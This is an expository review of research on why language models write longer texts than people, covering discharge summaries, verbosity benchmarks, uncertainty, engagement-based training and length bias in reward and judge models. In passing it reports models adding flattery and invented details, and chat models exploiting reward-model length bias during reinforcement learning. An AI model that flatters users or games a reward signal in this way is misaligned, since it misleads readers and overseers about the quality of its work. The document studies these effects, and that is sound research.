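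### Summaries of a hospital stay

Discharge summaries, which tell other doctors what happened during a hospital stay, are the clearest case of a model writing less than people. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital in April 2025. GPT-4o's summaries averaged 124 words, 39% fewer than the physicians' 204.

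Clinicians who didn't know who had written each version rated the model's summaries as more concise but less complete, and found no significant difference in correctness. Both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. The lower completeness suggests that some of the 80-word difference was content that doctors wanted.

The prompt may explain much of the brevity, since it told the model to prioritise clinically relevant information and leave out routine details. By contrast, GPT-4's letters in *Comparison of the Quality of Discharge Letters Written by Large Language Models and Junior Clinicians* (2024) scored higher than the clinicians' for the information they provided but lower for conciseness. The choice of model also affects length. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), six small open-weight models given the same task wrote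 discharge summaries with average lengths ranging from 248 words for Falcon3 to 445 for Meditron3-Phi4.

In these comparisons of notes and summaries, the longer version generally contained more information, but in the email experiment, replies got longer without including more of the key facts. The amount of source material probably explains the difference. A hospital record contains far more detail than a summary needs, so a model that writes at length can include more facts from the record. A one-line instruction provides few facts, so if a model's texts tend towards a typical length, as the rewriting experiments suggest, the model has to reach that length by adding elaboration, courtesies or invented details.

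Short records can also need much more text when they are rewritten for a different reader. Suppose a doctor's note reads "AF. Continue apixaban 5 mg BD." A plain-language version for the patient might be "You have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. Keep taking 5 mg of apixaban twice a day to help prevent them." The note has 6 words and the plain version has 25, a length ratio of about 4.2. The added words explain the abbreviations, the illness and the purpose of the drug.

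## What is the added text made of, and do conversational habits explain it?

In the email experiment, the model's longer replies contained no more of the key facts, so most of the extra text must have been something else. Researchers have mostly studied such additions in answers to short questions, because it is easy to judge how much text those answers need. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) includes a range of overlong answers, which contain most of the additions that users complain about.

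| Addition | Example |
|---|---|
| Restating the request | "The command to display the status of the working directory and staging area is" |
| Preamble | "Here's a breakdown of the key events" |
| Praise | "That's an excellent question!" (the user had asked who discovered penicillin) |
| Caveat | "Note that impurities or changes in pressure can shift the freezing point slightly" |
| Repeated point | A line of Java code, given as the answer and again inside an example |
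| Heading | "Git Status Command", above a command of two words |
| Summary | "In summary: Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident" |
| Closing offer | "Is there something specific you'd like to know about the number 1" |

When a model rewrites an email, it puts some of these additions outside the email, such as a preamble ("Here's a more polished draft") or an offer to adjust the tone. A user who copies the new version will leave these out. Caveats, repeated points and summaries usually end up inside the email, where the recipient has to read them. In the padded workshop email, 46 of the 90 words of padding were pleasantries, and the other 44 announced, justified or repeated the email's content.

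### How much of an answer is conversation?

That email was invented, so counts from real answers are more informative. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questions from five collections, most of them factual, and found that the models' answers were nearly always longer than the reference answers. For questions about tweets, the reference answers averaged 4 tokens, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's averaged 13 and GPT-4o mini's averaged 23.

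Two of the researchers then marked up 500 answers by hand, assigning each stretch of text to one of six categories.

| Category | Share of the text |
|---|---|
| Minimal answer, right or wrong | about 42% |
| Additional helpful information | about 21% |
| Irrelevant text | about 18% |
| Explanations and reasoning | about 11.5% |
| Conversational text | about 5.2% |
| Redundant text | about 2% (the remainder) |

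The conversational category covers politeness, friendly remarks and offers such as "Let me know if you need anything else". Deleting it would shorten these answers by only about 5%. If the same proportions held for rewritten texts, conversational habits would explain very little of the added length, and most of it would come from information and explanations that nobody asked for.

Two of the other shares are reasons for caution. The irrelevant text came mainly from Llama 3 and Phi-3 models, apparently because they failed to stop. Phi-3-mini averaged more than 1,200 tokens on every collection, including the questions about tweets. The share of redundant text may be too low because Poddar and colleagues ran the models with a setting that discourages repeated tokens. The two markers also disagreed most about this category.

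Models added less when the answer was in a text they had been given, such as a tweet or a summary of a novel. They added more background and conversational text when answering open questions. Someone who asks for a rewrite also supplies a text, so a rewrite may contain less outside information than these averages suggest.

The extra text is partly a default that users can change. Adding "Only provide the minimal answer" to the prompt cut the length by about 60% on average, and "Answer briefly" cut it by about 38%. But models don't cleanly separate conversational text from useful content. When Poddar and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B to leave out conversational elements, it sometimes dropped explanations and useful background too.

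### Measuring the excess

Borisov and colleagues built a benchmark, YapBench, to compare how much different models add. Each of its 304 prompts has a baseline, the shortest answer the researchers considered correct, clear and sufficient. Sixty prompts are nearly empty or too vague to act on, such as "42" or "fix this", and their baseline is a short request for clarification or an acknowledgement. Another 126 are factual questions with answers such as "Jupiter", and 118 ask for a single line of code.

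For each prompt, the excess is the number of characters beyond the baseline:

excess = max(0, answer length − baseline length)

If the baseline answer is "0" and the model takes 147 characters to explain at what temperature water freezes, the excess is 146. An answer shorter than the baseline scores 0. Borisov and colleagues take the median excess in each of the three categories, so that a few very long answers don't dominate, then average the three medians to get an index. They tested 76 models, counting versions with and without a reasoning mode separately. The table shows a selection.

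| Model | Vague input | Factual question | Line of code | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of these models, had the lowest index of all 76, but the overall trend towards wordier models is weak. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and index was 0.21, which isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.12). Release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. The newest models in the published ranking date from December 2025, so the ranking can't show whether the trend continued in 2026.

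The baselines are also very strict. "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." has an excess of 43 characters, because "Jupiter" would have been enough. On factual questions, the typical excess of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 is roughly what a full sentence adds to a bare answer, which few readers would call padding. Nearly three quarters of each model's index comes from the vague prompts. GPT-4o added the most text around lines of code.

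YapBench tests short questions and commands, not reformulation, so a model's rank doesn't predict how much it will lengthen a letter it is asked to rewrite. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct. They argue that nearly any current model can answer such easy prompts, but a wrong answer would still score as well as a right one of the same length.

They also estimate the cost of the excess with a measure they call YapTax, which multiplies the number of extra tokens by the model's price per token and gives the average cost for 1,000 prompts. At prices from the end of 2025, it came to $2.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $1.39 for GPT-4. GPT-4 had the third-lowest index of all the models but one of the ten highest costs, largely because its tokens are expensive. The measure is useful for budgeting but isn't a good way to rank models by wordiness.

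A rewritten letter has no agreed minimal version, so YapBench's method is hard to apply to it. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, propose a measure that needs no reference text. A model shortens the answer in three ways: by summarizing it in new words, by selecting its most relevant sentences, and by deleting every word it can spare. The score is the average of the three length ratios:

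score = (summary / answer + selected sentences / answer + pruned text / answer) / 3

Ghafari and colleagues define the terms slightly differently, but only this reading fits their results, in which answers that people found more concise tended to score higher. If three shortened versions of a 100-word answer have 40, 50 and 60 words, the score is 0.5.

Ghafari and colleagues tested the measure on answers about 50 Wikipedia pages and on versions deliberately padded using GPT-4o. The scores agreed fairly well with three people's ratings (rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.63, depending on the model that did the shortening). They also matched people's choice of the more concise answer in 90% to 94% of comparisons, while asking a model directly matched it only 39% of the time. But the padded versions had to be noticeably longer than the originals, so a simple word count, which the researchers didn't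 try, might have done just as well.

This measure doesn't distinguish padding from text the reader needs. If a model cut the 70-word workshop email back to the 40 words of Sam's notes in all three ways, the email would score 0.57, as if 43% of it were surplus, although none of it is padding. Ghafari and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing financial disclosures that look redundant but have to stay. A fairer test of a rewrite would tell the shortening model who the reader is and what the format requires.

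### Do models write more when they are unsure?

People sometimes talk around a question when they don't know the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, looked for something similar in models. They call it verbosity compensation when a prompt asks for a concise response and the model gives one that could be shorter without losing information.

Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models about 2,360 questions and told them to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. The questions covered research papers, encyclopedia articles, books, film scripts and exam subjects. Every correct answer was at most three words long, and any response of more than three tokens counted as verbose.

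All 14 models gave some verbose responses on all five sets of questions. Llama 3 70B had the lowest rate, at 13.6%. GPT-4o averaged 29.4%, with a peak of 50.4% on questions about books and films. Mistral 7B's average is listed as 74.2%, but that is higher than its rate on any single set. The mean of its five rates is 53.6%.

The researchers examined verbose responses that weren't fully correct and found five types. Some were vague. For example, a model asked for the size of a dataset answered "It is very large" when the paper gave the number 3,029. Others repeated words from the question, listed several candidates that might include the right answer, added unrequested detail, or contained needless formatting. The mix depended on the model and the task. When Gemini 1.5 Flash was verbose on exam questions, it repeated the question in 68% of the cases examined, but on research papers it most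 often listed several answers.

Verbose responses were usually less accurate. On average, concise responses contained 12 percentage points more of the correct answer's words, even though longer responses have more chances to include them. The largest gap was 27.6 points, for Llama 3 70B on research papers. In a few cases the verbose responses did better, by up to 9.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty in four models and found that it rose with the length of the response. For the open-weight models, they measured how low a probability the model assigned to its own tokens, and for the closed one, how much repeated answers to the same question differed. They suggest a mechanism based on the first token. When a model is confident, a token that begins the answer is clearly more probable than the others. When it isn't, the probability is spread over many tokens, and the model may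 start with a safe one, such as a word from the question. A sentence can't end there, so the model has to keep writing.

Part of the link between length and error comes from how the researchers selected the questions. A correct answer with nothing added had at most three words, so it nearly always counted as concise, but a wrong answer could be any length. If a model gave the wrong person's name and the name took four tokens, the response counted as both verbose and wrong, though it contained no padding. Hard questions would therefore produce a gap in accuracy between concise and verbose responses even if uncertainty never led a model to add text.

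Another of their experiments helps separate the effect of the question from that of the model. Whenever a weaker model gave a verbose response, they put the question to a stronger one and kept its response instead. With Mistral 7B followed by GPT-4o, 16.2% of the final responses were verbose. Based on the two models' separate rates, the figure would be about 15% if their verbosity were independent. For the two other pairs of models, the figures were 10.8% and 11.6%, compared with about 7% if independent. Some questions seem to make models wordy in general, but much of the verbosity is specific to one model.

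### What happens when the source is vague?

A model may not know what the user wants even when the request contains no difficult question. For example, the note "workshop moved, bring figures" leaves out the date, the room and the kind of figures. A model asked to turn it into an email can ask for these details, write a short email without them, or add general remarks in their place.

Translation provides the closest evidence. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined eight models' translations from English into eight languages for an annual competition. Apart from refusals to translate, the additions were mostly alternative versions and explanatory notes. The main trigger was short source texts without enough context. Given only "more miniature stuff", Gemini 1.5 Pro offered two German versions and explained when each is suitable.

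Of the outputs with such commentary, 83% offered more than one translation, and most of these came from Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4 and Aya 23 added almost nothing when translating the same sources. So a vague source can prompt additions but doesn't make them inevitable. Briakou and colleagues report that asking for the translation "and nothing else" works quite well.

The alternatives can be useful. Someone translating three words without context may be glad to learn that one version is informal, but the same commentary would be a nuisance if software pasted the output straight into a web page.

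YapBench's vague prompts show a less useful response to missing information. Gemini 3 Flash responded to the prompt "42" with facts about molybdenum, rainbows, a baseball player and Spider-Man. Borisov and colleagues see such answers as a general tendency to offer help instead of asking what the user meant. The same tendency could lead a model to add material when it writes an email from a brief note.

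None of these studies compared how models rewrote a vague and a detailed version of the same note. Short texts tend to be vague, so models in the rewriting experiments could have lengthened them because information was missing, because models tend towards a typical length, or both. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the note's length fixed while varying how specific it is.

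An assistant can ask the user instead of filling the gap. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who used an assistant to make plans were somewhat more satisfied when it asked clarifying questions (an average rating of 5.3 versus 4.9). They also felt less need to double-check its responses, although their trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly.

### Are closing offers meant to keep people talking?

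Friendly phrases and offers of more help may have become common because raters preferred answers that contained them, and training reinforced the habit without anyone planning it. Or developers may have deliberately chosen a training signal that would keep people using their products for longer.

Closing offers of further help are older than today's chat models. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) describes a chat assistant staffed by human workers. The workers often couldn't tell whether a user had finished, so they asked. Because each worker judged this differently, some users got the question several times near the end of a conversation, and one replied "Why keep asking?" A model trained on conversations like these could learn the phrase without being rewarded for it.

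Ratings give little support to the idea that people reward closing questions. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. For each pair, another model judged which answer showed a given trait more strongly. If the trait distinguishes a share q of the pairs, and voters choose the answer with more of it in a share p of those, then

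strength = q × (2p − 1)

The strength was 0.16 for being more verbose and 0.17 for more structured formatting. If every pair differed in verbosity, 0.16 would mean that the wordier answer won 58% of the votes. The strength was −0.03 for ending with a follow-up question, so voters slightly disfavoured it. These are correlations, and answers that end with a question may differ in other ways. Voters might also respond differently to an offer phrased as a statement, such as "Let me know if you need anything else".

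Other groups of raters may have different preferences. Movva et al., in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that Reddit users preferred informality and jokes, while the annotators of two other collections disliked them. We therefore can't infer from one website's votes what every developer's raters rewarded.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Meta with its own users. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart, a reaction that users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

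The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the one with none. It was also more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. But both versions trained for hearts ended their messages with a question such as "How can I help you further?" only about half as often. They said goodbye more often, with the share of messages containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%. People tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the training favoured messages that sounded like an ending. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished.

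The warmer answers were about the same length, 1% longer with the lower weight and 2% shorter with the higher one. Han and colleagues had made sure the reward model's scores depended little on length, so their result shows that training can add warmth without adding text. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer left length uncontrolled.

This experiment also makes it harder to separate habits that training rewarded from features designed to prolong use. The researchers chose hearts as the reward partly because they correlated with continued use. New users whose share of first-day answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Yet training on that reward made closing questions rarer.

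*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a more direct attempt to prolong use. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a conversation would continue, and used it to improve a chatbot's responses. In a 30-day test on new users, people left at a slower rate when the chatbot used this or either of two related reward models than when it used none. So at least one chatbot's developers did train for longer conversations, but a conversation can grow through more messages without any single message becoming longer.

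Longer answers may go with shorter conversations. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026), an assistant with an extraverted style averaged 146 words per response and 4.19 turns per conversation, while one with a conscientious style averaged 90 words and 4.85 turns. The difference in turns is small and the styles differed in more than length, but the result gives no reason to think that padding keeps people talking.

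The evidence that developers lengthen answers to increase use is therefore weak, and even weaker for reformulation. These experiments measured chat, where an offer of help invites another message to the model. In a rewritten email, "please do not hesitate to reach out" invites a message to the sender, which doesn't keep the user in the app. Business emails contained that phrase long before chat models existed, so a simpler explanation is that models imitate ordinary emails.

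## Do people, reward models and judge models prefer longer answers?

Preference training can make a chat model wordy without any developer intending it. If people choose longer answers more often than the quality of those answers justifies, the reward model can learn this bias from their choices and pass it on to the chat model, perhaps in a stronger form. Developers also use judge models, which compare or grade other models' answers, to produce choices for training and to rank finished models.

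### From choices to scores

The usual formula for turning reward scores into the probability of a preference comes from Bradley and Terry, two statisticians who published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. A compact way to write this Bradley–Terry formula is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Training adjusts a reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, without accounting for the reasons behind them. If longer answers win more often in the data, the model can fit the data better by adding a little to the score for each extra word, even if the judges cared about something that tends to come with length rather than length itself.

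Suppose two rewrites of an email are equally faithful and clear, but one has 100 words and the other has 160. The reward model has learned to add a spurious 0.01 points per word, so it scores the longer rewrite 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 points higher. Since σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65, it predicts a 65% chance that a judge would prefer the longer version, when the correct figure is 50%.

Reinforcement learning can turn this modest lead into a strong habit, because it pushes the chat model towards high scores instead of reproducing the 65%. How strong it becomes depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the model that best balances reward and penalty satisfies

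new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r / β)

If the chat model was equally likely to write either email before training, the odds of the longer one become e^(0.6 / β) to 1. With β = 1, that is a 65% chance again. With β = 0.2, the odds are e^3, or about 20 to 1, and the model writes the longer email 95% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum, and the training algorithm may affect length in other ways, but a weak penalty allows a small bias to grow.

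### How much of the reward is length?

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) followed length through all of these steps, using three collections of preferences. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes on a website decided which of two answers to a technical question was better. In RLCD, a model wrote a good and a bad reply in each conversation, the bad one after an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and nobody compared them. For each collection, the researchers trained a reward model and then used it to train a Llama model with 7 billion parameters.

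| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the preferred answer in the data is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens afterwards | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that length doesn't explain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate after training with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

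The win rates are against the same model before reinforcement learning, and the judges were OpenAI models set up to imitate human annotators.

People mildly preferred longer answers in WebGPT, choosing them 55.7% of the time. A reward model given only which answer was longer would learn to score that answer about 0.23 points higher (ln(0.557 / 0.443)). But when Singhal and colleagues scored sets of eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The reward models relied on length much more than the choices in their training data would suggest.

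This seems to happen because length is easy to learn. For most training pairs, the reward model never became confident about which answer was better. When it was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, and in nearly all of its confident mistakes, people had chosen the shorter one. A slight imbalance in people's choices can therefore become a strong bias in the reward model.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain from training came from length. They grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so length accounted for nearly all of the gain. It accounted for about three quarters of the gain on RLCD and just under half on Stack, where the answers were already close to the length limit.

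The 2% figure for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with three times the drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The share that length didn't explain was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD, so the conclusion still holds.

They also dropped the reward model and rewarded length alone:

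reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Here L is the target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is highest at the target, so it doesn't encourage endless text. Models trained this way won about as often as those trained with a real reward model.

Length alone did not determine which answers the judges preferred. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, the picks on WebGPT and RLCD were longer than the answers from length-only training but won just 48% and 52% of comparisons. Removing the drift penalty from length-only training also produced longer answers in those two settings, with win rates of 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the model has to reach its target by being more descriptive. On WebGPT, length-only training came within two points of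 ordinary training's win rate with 118 tokens instead of 230, so the other 112 tokens seem to have made almost no difference.

### Countermeasures that failed

Singhal and colleagues tried seven countermeasures, and none worked in all three settings. Four changed the reinforcement learning: a stronger drift penalty, rescaled rewards, a deduction for length, and leaving long answers out of training. The last two made training fail altogether in two of the three settings. Where the changes worked, answers were usually shorter than with ordinary training but longer than before reinforcement learning, and the judges never preferred them to answers from ordinary training.

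The other three changed how the reward model learned. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that, at every difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, falling from 0.67 to 0.62. Another method added pairs in which an answer to the question asked was preferred to an answer to a different question. This weakened the correlation without lowering accuracy, but the trained models still wrote more than before. Training only on pairs that the reward model found hard didn't help either.

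Balancing did succeed on Stack. The trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and beat the answers from ordinary training, which averaged 257 tokens, 57% of the time. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to lengthen answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that technical answers may have other features that the reward model can easily learn.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) also found that scores rose strongly with length when they rated 4,000 answers using a reward model trained on human choices that Anthropic had collected. They blame annotators who favour longer text, though they assume this rather than measure it. To correct for it, they train a small second model alongside the reward model to absorb the effect of length, then discard the second model before reinforcement learning.

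### Newer reward models

Developers have since filtered their training data to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they used a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length (about 170 to 180 words on average) and a padded version of the correct one, averaging 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

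All five reward models failed this test. The oldest, based on the DeBERTa model, did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths but usually picked the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models instead scored a wrong solution above a correct one more often when the correct one was long.

Fein and colleagues correct the bias without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and calculates the score from it. They average the activations of the padded correct solutions, subtract the average for the concise correct ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. For any new answer with activation h, they remove the part that lies along p:

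h_new = h − (p · h) p

The reward model then calculates its score from h_new. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model. Average accuracy across the five models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, the average share of correct picks rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

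Newer reward models don't necessarily penalize length in general. On RewardBench 2, the scores of the leading model, Skywork-Llama-8B, still rose with length, with a correlation of 0.27 before the correction and 0.31 after it, though the longer answers may have been better. Researchers can change the length of a mathematical answer while holding its correctness fixed, but an email has no answer key, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended writing is harder to test. Removing one bias can also strengthen another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length during training, answers got shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

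In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward and judge models directly with people. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena users and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to be more verbose. GPT-4o then rewrote that version back to normal verbosity, so that both texts in a pair were rewrites and differed mainly in length. In one example, a ten-word sentence about the effects of exercise on the heart, muscles and stress has a 41-word verbose version, which includes "muscular fortification through resistance training".

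The models chose the verbose version 60.1% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran similar tests for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with three people judging each pair. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. When little else differed, people slightly disliked these five features on average (a correlation of −0.12 between a feature's presence and their choices), while a reward model favoured them (+0.36).

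These pairs are close to reformulation because both versions express the same answer, but some of the verbose text is new. In the exercise example, the verbose version adds that the activity should last at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would want to know. When the reward models were trained on extra pairs in which the verbose version loses, their disagreement with people about length fell by only 3.4 percentage points.

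### How length affected the leaderboards

Judge models became influential through AlpacaEval. In this test, a model answers 805 requests, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed set that GPT-4 Turbo itself wrote. The model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length could change this score. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against its own answers by definition. It scored 22.9% when asked to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

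Their correction estimates how much of each win is due to length, then removes that part. They fit a formula to the judge's past decisions:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model + φ × tanh(d) + request)

The first term represents the model's general strength, and the last accounts for the model doing better on some requests than others. The variable d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh levels off at 1, so an enormous difference has little more effect than a large one. The number φ measures how much length matters for that model. To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set d to 0, as if the two answers were equally long.

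Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, φ is 1, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer. It wins σ(tanh 1) ≈ 68% of comparisons, and the correction brings this back to 50%.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9% when concise to 51.6% when verbose. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, increased from 0.94 to 0.98, though chance could explain this (p = 0.07). If the increase is real, the judge model favoured length more than the voters did. The correction doesn't remove all the effects of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected score between 23% and 29% just by changing the requested length.

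Chatbot Arena's voters favour longer answers too. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, which ran the site, adds length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula alongside the models' strengths. It measures length as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one. The length coefficient was 0.249, while those for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal one would get about 56% of the votes, since σ(0.249) ≈ 0.56. That is close to the figures for WebGPT and for the later analysis of Arena votes by Findeis and colleagues.

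Even a small advantage can change the ranking of closely matched models. Correcting for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 15th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 8th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 5th. LMSYS warns that the analysis can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality that comes with it, such as the worked steps of a solution.

Such corrections are now common practice. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking from September 2025 that is based on people's votes and corrects for length, formatting and loading time. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, now also corrects for how positive an answer sounds, as its *Sentiment Control* explains. But the corrections change only the rankings, so a developer who trains a reward model on the original votes still trains it on the voters' preference for length.

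### Judge models in 2026

Recent judge models differ widely in how they respond to length. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five of them 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but intended to be no better. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge model | Length bias |
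|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, the two negative scores could easily be due to chance, so they are better evidence of no strong length bias than of a preference for short answers. Four of the five judges favoured answers with headings and lists over the same content in plain prose much more strongly than GPT-4o did, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who checked 30 of these pairs preferred the formatted version only 57% of the time.

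*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with people in several languages and finds a similar spread. Compared with people, Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer answers 9.9 points more and GPT-4o-mini 11.3 points more, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less. When people called a pair a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. People's preferences also varied by language, and in Hindi they judged the longer answer more relevant 85.6% of the time.

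*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, and they also tended to rank longer answers higher. An answer twice as long as another to the same question ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for which model wrote it. This isn't necessarily bias, because an answer that covers more symptoms or warnings may be more useful to a patient.

### How much of the preference is earned?

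Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges mostly reward information, which tends to increase with length. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers whether the answer is correct, consistent and inoffensive, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy, or roughly how hard the text is to predict from the request.

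The paper tested this with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. Repeating an answer three times added length but no information, and the result won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. But when GPT-4 could include more relevant information, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. A prompt asking for a detailed, relevant and logical answer raised GPT-4's AlpacaEval win rate from 50% to 70%.

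Soumik's results support part of this argument. When one of two answers had been cut off, all five judges chose the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases, including the two judges with no clear bias towards length. A preference for longer answers can therefore be reasonable, and removing it entirely would reward answers that leave things out. Hu and colleagues instead compare answers of similar length. Measured this way, models trained with DPO still improved, but less than on the original AlpacaEval, so length had exaggerated the improvement.

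Their measure doesn't account for whether the reader wanted the information. A surprising fact about the history of penicillin adds to the entropy of an answer even if the user asked only who discovered the drug. In one of their examples, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

The argument is also weaker for reformulation. A question leaves open how much information the answer should contain, so a detailed answer may deserve to win, but a rewrite takes its content from the original text. Adding information that the writer didn't include in the original email is a mistake, unless the new reader needs it as explanation. A judge that sees only the finished emails may reward this mistake because it can't detect the addition.

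### Tests on summaries

OpenAI's early work on RLHF tested length bias in summarization, a kind of reformulation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries. They used posts whose original summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, partly to limit the effect of length. The models still learned to write longer summaries than the people who had written the posts.

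Some of the improvement was due to that extra length. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for it by fitting a formula much like the later one for AlpacaEval and setting the difference in length to zero. Length explained about a third of their larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage over a model that had only learned to imitate human summaries. After this correction, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly 5 percentage points less than before.

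In another of their experiments, people made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other people compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. When the edit made the summary longer, people and the larger reward model both preferred the edited version about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred it about 76% of the time, and the reward model only 63% to 66%, depending on which of the paper's two counts is used. People may have had a slight bias against shorter text, or the edits that shortened summaries may have been smaller improvements. Either way, the reward model undervalued cuts more than people did.

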